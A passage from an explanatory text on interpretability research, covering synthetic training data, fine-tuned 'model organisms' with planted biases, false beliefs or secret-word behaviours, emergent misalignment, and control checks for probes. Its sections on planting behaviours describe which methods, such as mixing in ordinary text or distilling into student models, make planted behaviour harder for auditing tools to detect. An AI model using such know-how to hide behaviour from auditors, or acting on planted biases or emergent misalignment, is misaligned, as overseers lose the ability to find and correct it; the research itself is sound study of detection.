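Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other group operations, which are rules for combining two elements, such as following one rotation with another. The extension needed more general mathematics because sines and cosines of this kind are specific to modular addition.

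### Sentences with known probabilities

Modular addition has one rule and 113 numbers. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) wanted data closer to the complexity of English but still from a known source. They used a probabilistic grammar, which is a list of rules, each with a probability, for replacing one symbol with others. One rule might replace a sentence with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and others might replace an adjective with "superb" or "dreadful".

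Because the probabilities are known, researchers can calculate how well a perfect model would do. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the words that occur. Suppose "superb" has probability 0.6 and "dreadful" 0.4. A model that predicts these values has a perplexity of 1.96, close to the 2 of an even choice between two words. A model that gives "superb" 0.9 and "dreadful" 0.1 has a perplexity of 2.68. No model can average below 1.96, so a perplexity near that figure means the model has learned the probabilities almost perfectly.

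To obtain realistic rules, Jumelet and Zuidema derived the grammar from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. The procedure repeatedly split grammatical categories into narrower ones and kept the splits that described the sentences better. The resulting grammar had 2.5 million rules and about 54,000 words. They used it to generate 7.5 million sentences and trained several small transformers on them from scratch. Some models predicted the next word, as GPT-2 does, while others filled in a hidden word using the words on both sides. The table shows the best model of each type.

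| Model design | Task | Lowest possible perplexity | Model's perplexity | Same design, original book text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Next word | 183.1 | 192.8 | 115.0 |
| DeBERTa | Hidden word | 63.9 | 71.1 | 41.1 |

DeBERTa's perplexity is 11% above the minimum, compared with 5% for GPT-2. Without the third column, DeBERTa would look much better than GPT-2 because its task is easier. Jumelet and Zuidema had to calculate the minimum for next-word prediction on a sample of only 1,100 words because the available program was slow.

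A known grammar also makes a failed probe easier to interpret. If a probe finds no sign of a grammatical rule in a model trained on ordinary English, the model may not have learned the rule, the probe may have missed it, or the rule may not be needed to predict English. When the rule generated the data, the third explanation is much less likely. Comparing the model's predictions with the true probabilities can help distinguish the other two.

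Jumelet and Zuidema trained a probe to identify each word's grammatical category, such as noun or verb, from DeBERTa's activations. They tested the probe on words that were not in its training set, so it could not rely on memorising each word's usual category. Its accuracy was about 90% from around the third of the model's eight layers onwards. The probe tended to do worse on words for which DeBERTa's probability was further from the true probability (rank correlation −0.51).

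They conclude that a model has to represent grammatical categories to predict well. But the probe also did better on words that were more probable under the grammar (0.54), so rare or surprising words may be hard for both the probe and the model. Comparing words with similar true probabilities would test this. Removing the category information from the activations would test more directly whether the model needs it.

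The last column of the table shows that models trained on the original book sentences had much lower perplexity, even though they had far fewer sentences to learn from. Real sentences therefore contain regularities that the grammar lost. A simple grammar can encode that "dog" is a noun and "bark" a verb, but not that dogs bark more often than cats do. Splitting the categories recovers only some of these links. The grammar also generates each sentence separately, so "The acting was superb" would not make praise any more likely in the next sentence. A study of how models carry sentiment from one sentence to another would need a different generator.

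### Database queries in steps

*TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with a strict form and a practical use. The model receives an English request and a description of a database table, and must write the matching query in SQL, a language for retrieving data. Each request has one correct query, so scoring is simple. The dataset varies the complexity of the query and the wording of the request separately.

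| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selecting columns from a table | Show the salaries of employees |
| 2 | Sorting, in 90% of queries | … from highest to lowest |
| 3 | Counts, sums, averages and extremes | Count the employees in each department |
| 4 | Conditions, in 80% of queries | … whose name contains "z" |
| 5 | Combining two tables | Join two tables on the user number |

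In the base wording, requests follow fixed templates and use the exact names of the table and columns. The synonym wording replaces 80% of table names and 50% of column names, so "earnings" may stand for a column called "salary". Language models wrote the requests in the third, freer wording. Harrasse and colleagues built nine of the 15 possible combinations, with 100,000 examples each. The synonym wording covers all five levels, the base wording covers the first three, and the free wording covers only the first.

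Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models, with 33 million, 500 million and about one billion parameters, rather than training models from scratch. The smallest had been trained on children's stories, and fine-tuning raised its score on the simplest queries from 2% to 93%. But what a model learned before fine-tuning can still shape the mechanism, so the SQL data may not fully explain it. They also warn that a model trained from scratch on only these queries could learn that every answer has the same outline.

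In an early experiment, Harrasse and colleagues changed names in either the request or the table description and observed which change affected the output. The smallest model, trained on the base wording, copied table names from the description and column names from the request. This shortcut works because the names in the request and description match exactly, so studying this model would have revealed a copying mechanism but no mechanism for matching words to columns. The researchers therefore used the synonym versions for the rest of the analysis.

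They then looked for the attention heads that matter for each part of a query. They used a fast approximation to activation patching on batches of 100 matched pairs, and kept connections that appeared consistently across 15 batches. Next they switched off all the other heads. The smallest model trained at level 1 kept 85% of its accuracy with 14 of its 32 heads.

The separate levels let researchers test whether a model reuses its mechanism for simpler queries on harder ones. For the model trained at level 3, the method selected 19 heads on level 1 queries, 16 on level 2 and 18 on level 3. In the published lists, 13 heads appear in all three sets, while random sets of the same sizes would share about six, which suggests considerable reuse. But the selected heads preserved 98% of the accuracy at level 1 and only 75% and 78% at levels 2 and 3, so they leave out more of what the harder queries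 require.

The method worked much less well on the larger models. Keeping only the selected heads preserved 5% to 10% of their accuracy, because many of the important connections involved MLPs. Harrasse and colleagues then kept every layer that contained a selected head. This preserved 72% of the 500-million-parameter model's accuracy, but it meant keeping 14 of 24 layers, so the result does little to identify which components the model relies on.

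Harrasse and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to choose components, selecting features that affected the output and tracing them back to attention heads and MLP neurons. They report that these circuits overlapped more with the patching circuits than random ones did. In the first layer, the overlap at level 1 was 87.5%, compared with 52.6% for random heads. The level 3 model is an exception on level 1 queries, where the overlap was 70%, compared with 75% for random heads. When both methods keep more than half of the heads, a large overlap is likely by chance.

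Even with controlled data, patching results varied a good deal between prompts at the same level, which may mean that each level still mixes several tasks.

### Choosing which rule a model learns

When several rules fit the training data perfectly, the choice of examples can affect which one a model learns. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies this with strings of brackets. A model has to accept strings such as "(())", in which every bracket is properly closed, and reject strings such as "((()". The training set leaves out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an invalid order.

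The training data omits strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly closed, so two rules fit every training example. Nested accepts only properly closed strings, and Equal-Count accepts any string with equal numbers of both brackets. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned. A model that learned Nested rejects them and has accuracy near 1, while one that learned Equal-Count accepts them and has accuracy near 0. In earlier work, some models trained on the same data learned Nested and others learned Equal-Count.

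The obvious way to teach Nested is to add some of the omitted strings with the right label. Wang and Murfet instead looked for further examples on which both rules already agree. Their theory uses the local learning coefficient, λ, which is low when many changes to a model's parameters leave its loss almost unchanged. In Bayesian learning, if solutions A and B fit n examples equally well, the odds in favour of A are roughly

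n^(λ_B − λ_A)

With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds favour the solution with the lower coefficient by 10,000^0.5 = 100 to 1. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, and Wang and Murfet treat the correspondence as a hypothesis.

They estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change λ for models of each type, and looked for strings that affected the two types differently. One group, "almost nested", consists of valid strings with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". Strings in another group, "almost equal", also have two more brackets of one kind than the other, but their closing brackets tend to come before the opening ones, as in "))()()". Strings in both groups break both rules, Nested and Equal-Count. Adding almost nested strings should make Nested less likely, and adding almost equal strings should make Equal-Count less likely.

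Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each kind and trained 100 new models on each of the three datasets, using ten random starting points and ten orderings of the data. Mean accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.310 with the original data, 0.004 with almost nested strings added, and 0.497 with almost equal strings added. All 100 models trained with the almost nested strings learned Equal-Count. Both additions contain only rejected strings but changed accuracy in opposite directions, so an increase in rejected examples cannot explain both results.

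The second change, the almost equal strings, was supposed to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count solutions, but it lowered the coefficient for both types, and by much more for Nested. The theory therefore predicted the direction of the shift correctly but not its cause. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes were too large for a method based on very small changes.

A sentiment dataset can have the same ambiguity. If every review containing "superb" is positive, a model can learn to interpret the word in context or to always count it as praise. The bracket result suggests that ordinary reviews, which both rules label correctly, could affect which rule the model learns. Checking the labels won't show which one it learned, so a researcher has to test the model on reviews such as "The acting was never superb".

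### Repetition and copying heads

The same approach can affect when a known component forms. Induction heads are attention heads that copy from earlier text. If "the cat" has appeared and "the" occurs again, they raise the score for "cat". Wang and Murfet trained two-layer models with three million parameters on ordinary text, but changed how much such repeated sequences counted in training. Induction heads hardly formed when these sequences had a weight of zero. At four times the normal weight, they formed earlier, and the models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two.

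In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) first asked which training samples matter most for these heads. They estimated each sample's influence from two gradients, which show how the sample changes a head's parameters and how those parameters change the head's copying score, and corrected for the curvature of the loss. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

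To test the estimates, they retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period in which the heads normally form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those samples sped it up. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. The final scores were similar in all conditions, so the influential samples mainly affected when the heads formed. The copying score kept rising even when they masked 95% of the samples in one interval.

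To make synthetic data, Chen and colleagues then gave the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, a language model. It described the patterns in these samples and wrote programs to generate more sequences like them. The table shows the copying score at the end of the training interval, with and without the synthetic sequences.

| Model | Ordinary data | With synthetic sequences | Increase |
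|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| Pythia-31M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

Patterns from the smallest model raised the largest model's score more than the largest model's own patterns, which gave a score of 0.521. In the smallest model, synthetic sequences worked better than influential natural samples up to 50,000 insertions, but natural samples worked better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the synthetic sequences, which the programs produce from a finite set of patterns.

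Chen and colleagues also measured learning from context, as how much better the models predicted words late in a long text than words near the start. This measure rose and fell with the copying score. They regard this as causal evidence that induction heads support learning from context, though they accept that hidden confounders are possible. Changing the training data can affect everything the model learns from it, whereas activation patching changes one chosen activation. Repetitive text, for example, could strengthen induction heads and, separately, other components that use context. Retraining with the same added text while disabling the induction heads would help separate these effects.

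### Data with natural structure

Synthetic training data may be too simple for researchers to learn much about language models from it. The sine and cosine mechanism suits numbers arranged in a circle, but few concepts are arranged that way. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) argue in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* that the datasets used to evaluate interpretability methods typically lack the structure of natural data. Natural data is sparse because most concepts are irrelevant to most texts. Concepts also form hierarchies (spaniels are dogs, and dogs are animals), and a few are very common while many are rare.

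This structure can affect the methods themselves. When researchers enlarge a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. There is no reason to expect this splitting in a test dataset of unrelated features, so a method could do well on that dataset and still perform poorly on a language model. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* provides evidence that frequency patterns matter in training. Models with up to six billion parameters learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law.

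Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson respond with data based on percolation, a model from physics in which each point on a grid is occupied at random and neighbouring occupied points form clusters. At one critical density, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2), so clusters four times as large are 4^(5/2) = 32 times as rare. The clusters also have similar structure at every scale. Simulating this directly in many dimensions is impractical, so the researchers use a mathematically equivalent process that builds random trees.

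They obtain a hierarchy by starting with separate points and joining them in random order. Each time two groups merge, the merged group gets a new latent variable, a hidden number that helps to determine the target for every point in it. A point therefore has a series of latent variables, from one shared by its whole cluster down to one of its own. The network has to predict

y = (z₀ + z₁ + … + z_d) / √(1 + d)

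where z₀ belongs to the whole cluster and z_d to the single point. If a point has the values 1, −0.5 and 1.5, its target is 2/√3 = 1.15. A neighbour that shares the first two values but has −1 as its third has a target of −0.5/√3 = −0.29. The network receives only each point's position, and the researchers know every z.

They generated one dataset with a single cluster of 200,000 points and another with many clusters and two million points, from which they dropped clusters of fewer than 500 points. They trained a small network of three MLP blocks on each. The network explained 94% of the variance in the targets on the single-cluster dataset and 88% on the many-cluster dataset. Linear regression explained 51% and 39%, so the task requires nonlinear computation. But copying the target of the nearest known point explained 94% and 86%, so the network's accuracy doesn't show that it represents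 the hierarchy.

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson tested this with linear probes for the individual latent variables. Probes on the network's activations consistently had lower error than probes on the raw positions. This comparison serves the same purpose as a text-only baseline. The advantage was smaller for latent variables that covered more of a cluster, possibly because a point's position already indicates which broad group it belongs to.

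Probe error was similar in all three blocks, so the probes gave no evidence that the network builds the hierarchy layer by layer, from broad groups to narrow ones. Testing whether the network uses the latent variables would require causal interventions, as Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson acknowledge. Probes on an untrained network of the same shape would also be useful, because random nonlinear layers can make a property easier to read.

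The data only partly overcomes the objection. It is sparse and hierarchical, and its cluster sizes follow a power law, but it consists of numerical positions and targets rather than words and sentences. Its hierarchy describes which groups a point belongs to. Natural language has this kind of structure too, but it also has rules for combining phrases into sentences, like those in Jumelet and Zuidema's grammar. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson propose testing whether autoencoder features split on percolation data as they do on language models. If they do, researchers could compare each narrower feature with the known groups to see whether the split follows the hierarchy.

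## Fine-tuning data that plants one behaviour

Training from scratch gives researchers control over everything a model learns, but the resulting models are small and can do little beyond the task they were trained on. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, so researchers can add one known behaviour to a model that already writes fluent English. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the animals biologists study in the laboratory.

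Suppose the film researcher fine-tunes a model to praise every film by an invented director, Ada Quell. She then gives the model to a colleague who knows nothing about Quell, and sees whether his interpretability method reveals the bias. If the method found nothing in an ordinary model, she could not tell whether it had failed or there was nothing to find. Because she planted the bias, she knows which behaviour the method should find, but she does not know which components produce it. For that she would need a transformer with a known circuit, which the next section covers.

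### What goes into the data

The researcher can write conversations in which the assistant praises Quell's films. She can also write documents, such as news articles, that take Quell's brilliance for granted; training on these is called synthetic document fine-tuning. Or she can write pairs of responses, one admiring and one critical, and use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the admiring response more probable relative to the critical one.

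A model trained only on examples that praise one director's films may learn to praise all films. The matched examples therefore pair the same requests about other directors with ordinary verdicts. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took this approach with medical questions to plant three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, including a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. For each bias, a language model wrote 1,500 questions with the triggering feature and 500 without it. Training favoured the biased answer when the feature was present and the original answer when it was absent.

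The researcher should measure how often the model praises Quell's films and how often it praises other films. If the rates are 95% and 90%, the model has mostly learned to praise films in general.

The third ingredient is ordinary text, such as web pages or general conversations. Matched examples teach the model when to show the behaviour, but they are also about films, so only the ordinary text trains the model not to treat every input as a film review.

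### A new mechanism or a cover over an old one

Fine-tuning may build a new mechanism or make a small change to an existing one. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) studied this with small transformers that counted letters in strings from an artificial grammar. In one setting, 99.9% of the counting requests in pretraining were for the letter *a* and 0.1% for *b*. The fine-tuning data contained only requests for *b*, and in some versions every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*. In those versions, a model could answer correctly by counting the *a*s and adding 1.

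Models with this history counted *b*s well only when the test strings had the same pattern. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from models fine-tuned at a low learning rate restored much of their ability to count *a*s and made them worse at the new task. Probes could still read the number of *a*s from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, a small local change that reuses an old capability. In one case, though, fine-tuning at a higher learning rate on data without the shortcut changed where the model attended.

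The researchers also took models that wrote children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, one such model went from using twists in 12% of its stories to 56%. A comparison model that had never seen twists went from 12% to only 31%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/16, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. The gap between the two models would then be 9 stories against 5, which could be chance, but all six fine-tuned versions were ahead of the comparison model at that point.

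The models were very small, and the researchers had made sure that a reusable capability existed. The result still matters for planted behaviours, because if the bias towards Quell is a small addition to the mechanisms the model already uses for praise, it may be easier to find than a bias that developed throughout training.

### The subject of the training data shows through

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that planted behaviours can be unusually easy to detect. They examined 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven language models with one to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice, and six had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The last had been trained only on number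 sequences that cause a preference for cats.

The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they computed the average activation difference in the middle layer:

d = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

Minder and colleagues could identify the subject of the fine-tuning from d, which would have been close to zero here if fine-tuning had changed the model only on relevant text. They converted d into tokens with Patchscope, which inserts an activation into another prompt and reads the model's prediction. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. When they added multiples of d during generation, the cat-loving model answered a request for a joke about a barista with "cozy cat coffee".

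GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had learned, and a second language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. The table compares runs where GPT-5 saw results derived from d with runs where it saw only the models' normal answers.

| Evidence | Further prompts allowed | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
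| Normal answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low standard. For the false-fact models, GPT-5 could earn it by naming only the topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades required specific facts. Most of the successes therefore show that the topic was easy to identify, but not that GPT-5 recovered the planted belief.

The trace appears to be a form of overfitting. Every training document is about cakes, so a model can reduce its loss by always favouring cake-related text. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along d with the original model's. Three models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better, which is what one would expect from overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, did slightly worse on web text, but changes along control directions had a similar effect.

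Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no detectable trace. The signal from narrow fine-tuning was strong enough that GPT-5 did about as well when the fine-tuned model was compared with the model before its chat training. This comparison was harder because the differences also included everything chat training had changed.

A method can therefore score highly on narrowly fine-tuned models even if it cannot find behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Researchers still use such models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses ten of them, drawn from the same four kinds, to evaluate a tool for comparing two models. A new tool's score on these models is informative only if it is higher than the score of the simple average difference.

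The film researcher could add a control by fine-tuning a second model on balanced reviews of Quell's films, in the same format and quantity. If her colleague's method gives the same reading for both models, it has detected the subject of the data and not the bias.

### Mixing in ordinary text

If the trace comes from data on a single subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding up to 80,000 web texts to 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding just 4,000 reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio.

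The web texts also weakened the planted belief. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of the original model with only 4,000 web texts, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was smaller in the other two models. Some of the reduction in the trace may therefore come from planting the behaviour less strongly.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until different versions of a model showed the planted behaviour about equally often. They examined the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

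Mixing equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. With another method, which converts activation differences directly into tokens, there was a moderate tendency for traces to be weaker. The two studies also used different models and different ways of reading them, so matching the strength of the behaviour may not fully explain why their results differ.

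Ordinary text mixed into the training data can itself change a model in detectable ways. Wang and colleagues compared biased medical models trained with and without general chat data. In all six comparisons, the chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. With one chat collection, 11.1% of the reasoning texts used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Adding chat data also had little potential benefit, because the activation differences of the models trained without it hardly revealed the biases. One possible reason is that the researchers trained the models only on which answer to choose, so the training responses contained little text on a common subject.

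The film researcher should therefore measure the trace before she adds anything. If she does add ordinary text, she should adjust the training until the bias is as strong as before, and check whether the model has picked up the style of the added text.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues planted each behaviour in seven ways. In six, they fine-tuned a finished model on conversations, documents or preference pairs, with or without unrelated data mixed in. In the seventh, they reran the DPO stage of the model's original training with part of the data changed to include the behaviour. This seventh method is closer to how a model might acquire an unwanted behaviour during development, and it usually produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for the oracles and for steering.

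Szablewski and colleagues also trained fresh models on the answers of the modified ones. The oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of cases in these students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models, even though the researchers had matched the strength of the behaviour. The rate was 10.8% for models with the repeated DPO stage and 4.8% for their students, the lowest of any group. Students of models trained by ordinary DPO had a rate of 6.0% and took far less computing power to produce. The researchers suggest that a student learns the behaviour in its teacher's normal style and so avoids the artificial style of the original fine-tuning data.

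Submarine models trained on newly generated data were generally harder to read than those trained on data adapted from existing collections, even when the behaviour and training method were the same. A method's score on one planted model is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on another model with the same behaviour. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference in a test with the cake models.

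But nobody knows how readable a naturally acquired bias would be, so low scores can't show which planting method produces the most realistic bias.

Wang and colleagues define realism differently, as similarity to the original model in knowledge, conversation, reasoning style and activations. By this standard, DPO did better than training directly on the desired answers, mostly because it preserved more medical accuracy. They could improve the result further by mixing the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models:

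W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_fine-tuned

The model keeps the whole change at q = 1 and is the original at q = 0. One model had a bias toward recommending aggressive treatment to young patients, and lowering q to 0.8 left that bias about as frequent as before. Lowering q also brought its medical accuracy and reasoning style closer to the original model's, but at 0.6 the bias was too infrequent to meet the researchers' threshold.

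The biases were not consistently easier or harder to find in models that were more similar to the original. Among models with the race bias, the activations of those with higher medical accuracy contained more information about the bias (rank correlation 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, the activations of those that conversed better contained less (−0.40). Similarity is also an imperfect standard because a model that acquired a bias in pretraining would have no unbiased original for comparison.

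Researchers can also plant the behaviour earlier. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains the behaviour into a model's pretrained version, then grafts the change onto the finished model. One test measures how differently a model treats real and made-up entities. In Llama, this gap was 28.6 percentage points before any planting, 18.6 after grafting and 11.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods therefore affected more than the intended behaviour, though grafting did less damage.

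### Emergent misalignment in an artificial world

Fine-tuning a model on one behaviour can have large side effects. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Researchers can use the artificial world in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* to study which properties of the data determine how far such a change spreads.

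The world consists of hidden "steps", which stand for ideas. Each step has its own small grammar, which can express it as several different token strings. A domain corresponds to a topic such as medicine and is a set of 16 steps with probabilities for moving from one to the next. A prompt follows a path of three to six steps through a domain. A task is a rule for choosing which steps form the answer, and each rule has two versions. In one task, the usual answer is the last step and the alternative is the first. The researchers label the usual answer aligned and the alternative misaligned, though neither is harmful in itself.

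They pretrained a model the size of GPT-2 Small on both versions, then trained it to give the usual answer everywhere. Finally, they fine-tuned it on alternative answers for one task in one domain and measured how much more often it gave alternative answers elsewhere. The table shows the increase across five domains in the first of their two worlds.

| Usual answer | Alternative answer | Increase, in percentage points |
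|---|---|---|
| First step that occurs once | First step that occurs repeatedly (fine-tuned task) | 84 to 93 |
| Most frequent step | Least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| Last step | First step | 28 to 39 |
| Two tasks based on position in the path | Opposite or middle positions | 11 to 21 |
| Majority step | Another step | about 0 |

For the fine-tuned task, the change was nearly as large in a domain that shared almost nothing with the training domain. These rules depend only on positions and counts, which work the same way in every domain, so this result is not very surprising.

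The second world includes rules that depend on which steps occur, such as choosing the first step that belongs to a set of 32 out of 64. The researchers varied task similarity by changing how many steps two such sets share, and varied domain similarity separately. Transfer fell as either decreased, but task similarity had the larger effect. The least similar task shared 16 steps with the fine-tuned one, as many as two random sets would share on average, so both scales run from identical to almost unrelated. Language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. For instance, the effects of harmful fine-tuning on medical advice spread more readily to advice about other subjects than to other tasks.

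Pretraining affected transfer to other domains for some tasks. On the hardest task, transfer rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of alternative answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, while on the easiest it stayed between 15% and 18%. In the first world, the change spread more widely from tasks that the model had learned well, but there were only six tasks, and they differed in their rules as well as their difficulty.

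The fine-tuning in the first world took ten steps of 16 examples, or at most 160 examples, after 3,000 steps of training on the usual answers. So few examples could have a large effect because the model had already learned both answers in pretraining, and fine-tuning only had to switch between them. This fits the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. It also suggests why planting a single behaviour is difficult, since changing a switch that many tasks share will affect all of them.

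Matched examples may help to contain the change. The artificial-world models were given none during the final fine-tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues report that matched examples helped the medical models show a bias only when the trigger was present. But normal behaviour spreads too. When the artificial-world researchers fine-tuned misaligned language models on good answers for a single task and subject, misalignment fell to near zero across a broad set of prompts in most cases. Too many ordinary reviews could similarly weaken the bias towards Quell.

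The film researcher therefore can't assume that her model has only the behaviour she wrote into the data. She needs to test whether its verdicts on other directors and on restaurants, and its summaries of negative reviews, have also become more favourable. If they have, a colleague who reports that the model describes everything favourably has found a real property, and the researcher's answer key should count that as correct.

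## Checking the method: control tasks and known answers

The researcher can check her colleague's method against known answers in the Quell model, but not in an ordinary model, where a faulty tool can give a wrong result even on a clean dataset. A probe may be powerful enough to learn labels that are unrelated to what the model computes, or it may detect a property that she didn't think to control. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 dimensions has about ten times as many weights as a set of 400 has prompts, so it can usually fit any labelling of them, including a random one.

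### Six checks on a probe

Suppose the researcher trains a probe on the crossed reviews described earlier, such as "The acting was always superb" and "The acting was never superb", and it gets the verdict right for 92% of the test prompts. She can run six checks, starting with the one that takes the least work.

The text-only baseline is a simple classifier trained on the words of each prompt, with the same training and test split as the probe. If it matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model computes anything beyond the words. No single word predicts the verdict in her set, so a classifier fitted to word counts should score about 50%. But a rule that only adds up words can do better if it gives one point for a positive adjective and one for "always" or "truly", and calls a review positive when it has two points. This rule fails on only one of the four rows, reviews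 like "never dreadful", so it scores 75%. A probe that scored 75% would therefore not show that the model combines the adverb with the adjective, whereas 92% is too high for such a rule. When the baseline itself scores well, as in the word-vector test of emotion directions, only the probe's lead over it is informative.

Next she shuffles the labels of both the training and held-out prompts, retrains the probe and tests it on the held-out prompts. The score should be about 50%. A clearly higher score indicates a fault in the procedure, such as testing on training prompts or reporting the best of many layers. With 128 independent test prompts, chance scores typically differ from 50% by about 4.4 percentage points, and the best of 12 unrelated scores would average about 57%. She should therefore compare her best layer's score on the real labels with the best layer's score from each of many shuffles.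 This check can't reveal a confounder, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with every property of the text.

For the third check, she replaces the words with random tokens but keeps each text's length and punctuation, then retrains the probe with the original labels. If the probe still scores well above 50%, length or format predicts the label. The film reviews at the start would fail this check badly, because counting words predicted their labels with 95% accuracy.

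Training the probe on the same network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the input and the probe alone. The untrained network still gives each word its own random vector and carries it through the residual stream, so a probe can learn which adjectives are positive if the same ones appear in the training and test prompts. If the trained model does no better, the probe's score doesn't depend on anything the model learned. On new adjectives, the probe on the untrained network should score at chance, because the network's vectors for "superb" and "splendid" are unrelated.

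Random directions are a control for steering and patching. If moving the activations along a random direction changes the answer as much as moving them equally far along the sentiment direction, the effect comes from the size of the disturbance. This test is easy to pass because a random direction barely overlaps with anything the model uses. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√768 = 0.036. Directions fitted to shuffled labels are a stricter control because they lie where the activations vary.

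Finally, she tests the probe separately on unseen words and unseen frames. If it scores 88% on new adjectives in the old frames but 60% on old adjectives in a new frame, it has learned something specific to the frames. The opposite pattern suggests that it has learned a list of words. Before attributing a low score to the probe, she should check that the model still answers correctly in the new frame.

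### How much a probe can memorise

Random labels can also measure a probe's capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For the film reviews, coin flips might put "superb" and "dull" in one class and "dreadful" and "charming" in the other. The test sentences are new but contain the same adjectives, so the probe can succeed only by memorising the class of each one. Hewitt and Liang define

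selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe scores 94% on sentiment and 64% on the random classes, while a probe with a hidden layer scores 96% and 92%. Their selectivities are 30 and 4 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on sentiment, but it could have learned almost any division of these adjectives, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about how the model represents sentiment.

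Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast when they probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for parts of speech. Linear probes and probes with hidden layers had similar accuracy, but the linear ones were much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a common way to restrain probes. It did not make the larger probes more selective, though other restrictions did. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second, but considerably less selective.

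Selectivity depends on the data as well as the probe, since a probe can more easily memorise a short word list with many examples per word. High selectivity also doesn't show which property the probe detects, because a probe for a confounder such as word frequency could be just as selective.

### Accurate probes for the wrong property

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurately a probe can detect a concept without having seen an example of it. They used ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected horse-free images that this probe had mislabelled as horses, and trained a second probe to distinguish them from other horse-free images.

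The second probe could detect horses even though its training data contained none. Across the 148 objects, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on false positives averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as those between an object and its usual surroundings.

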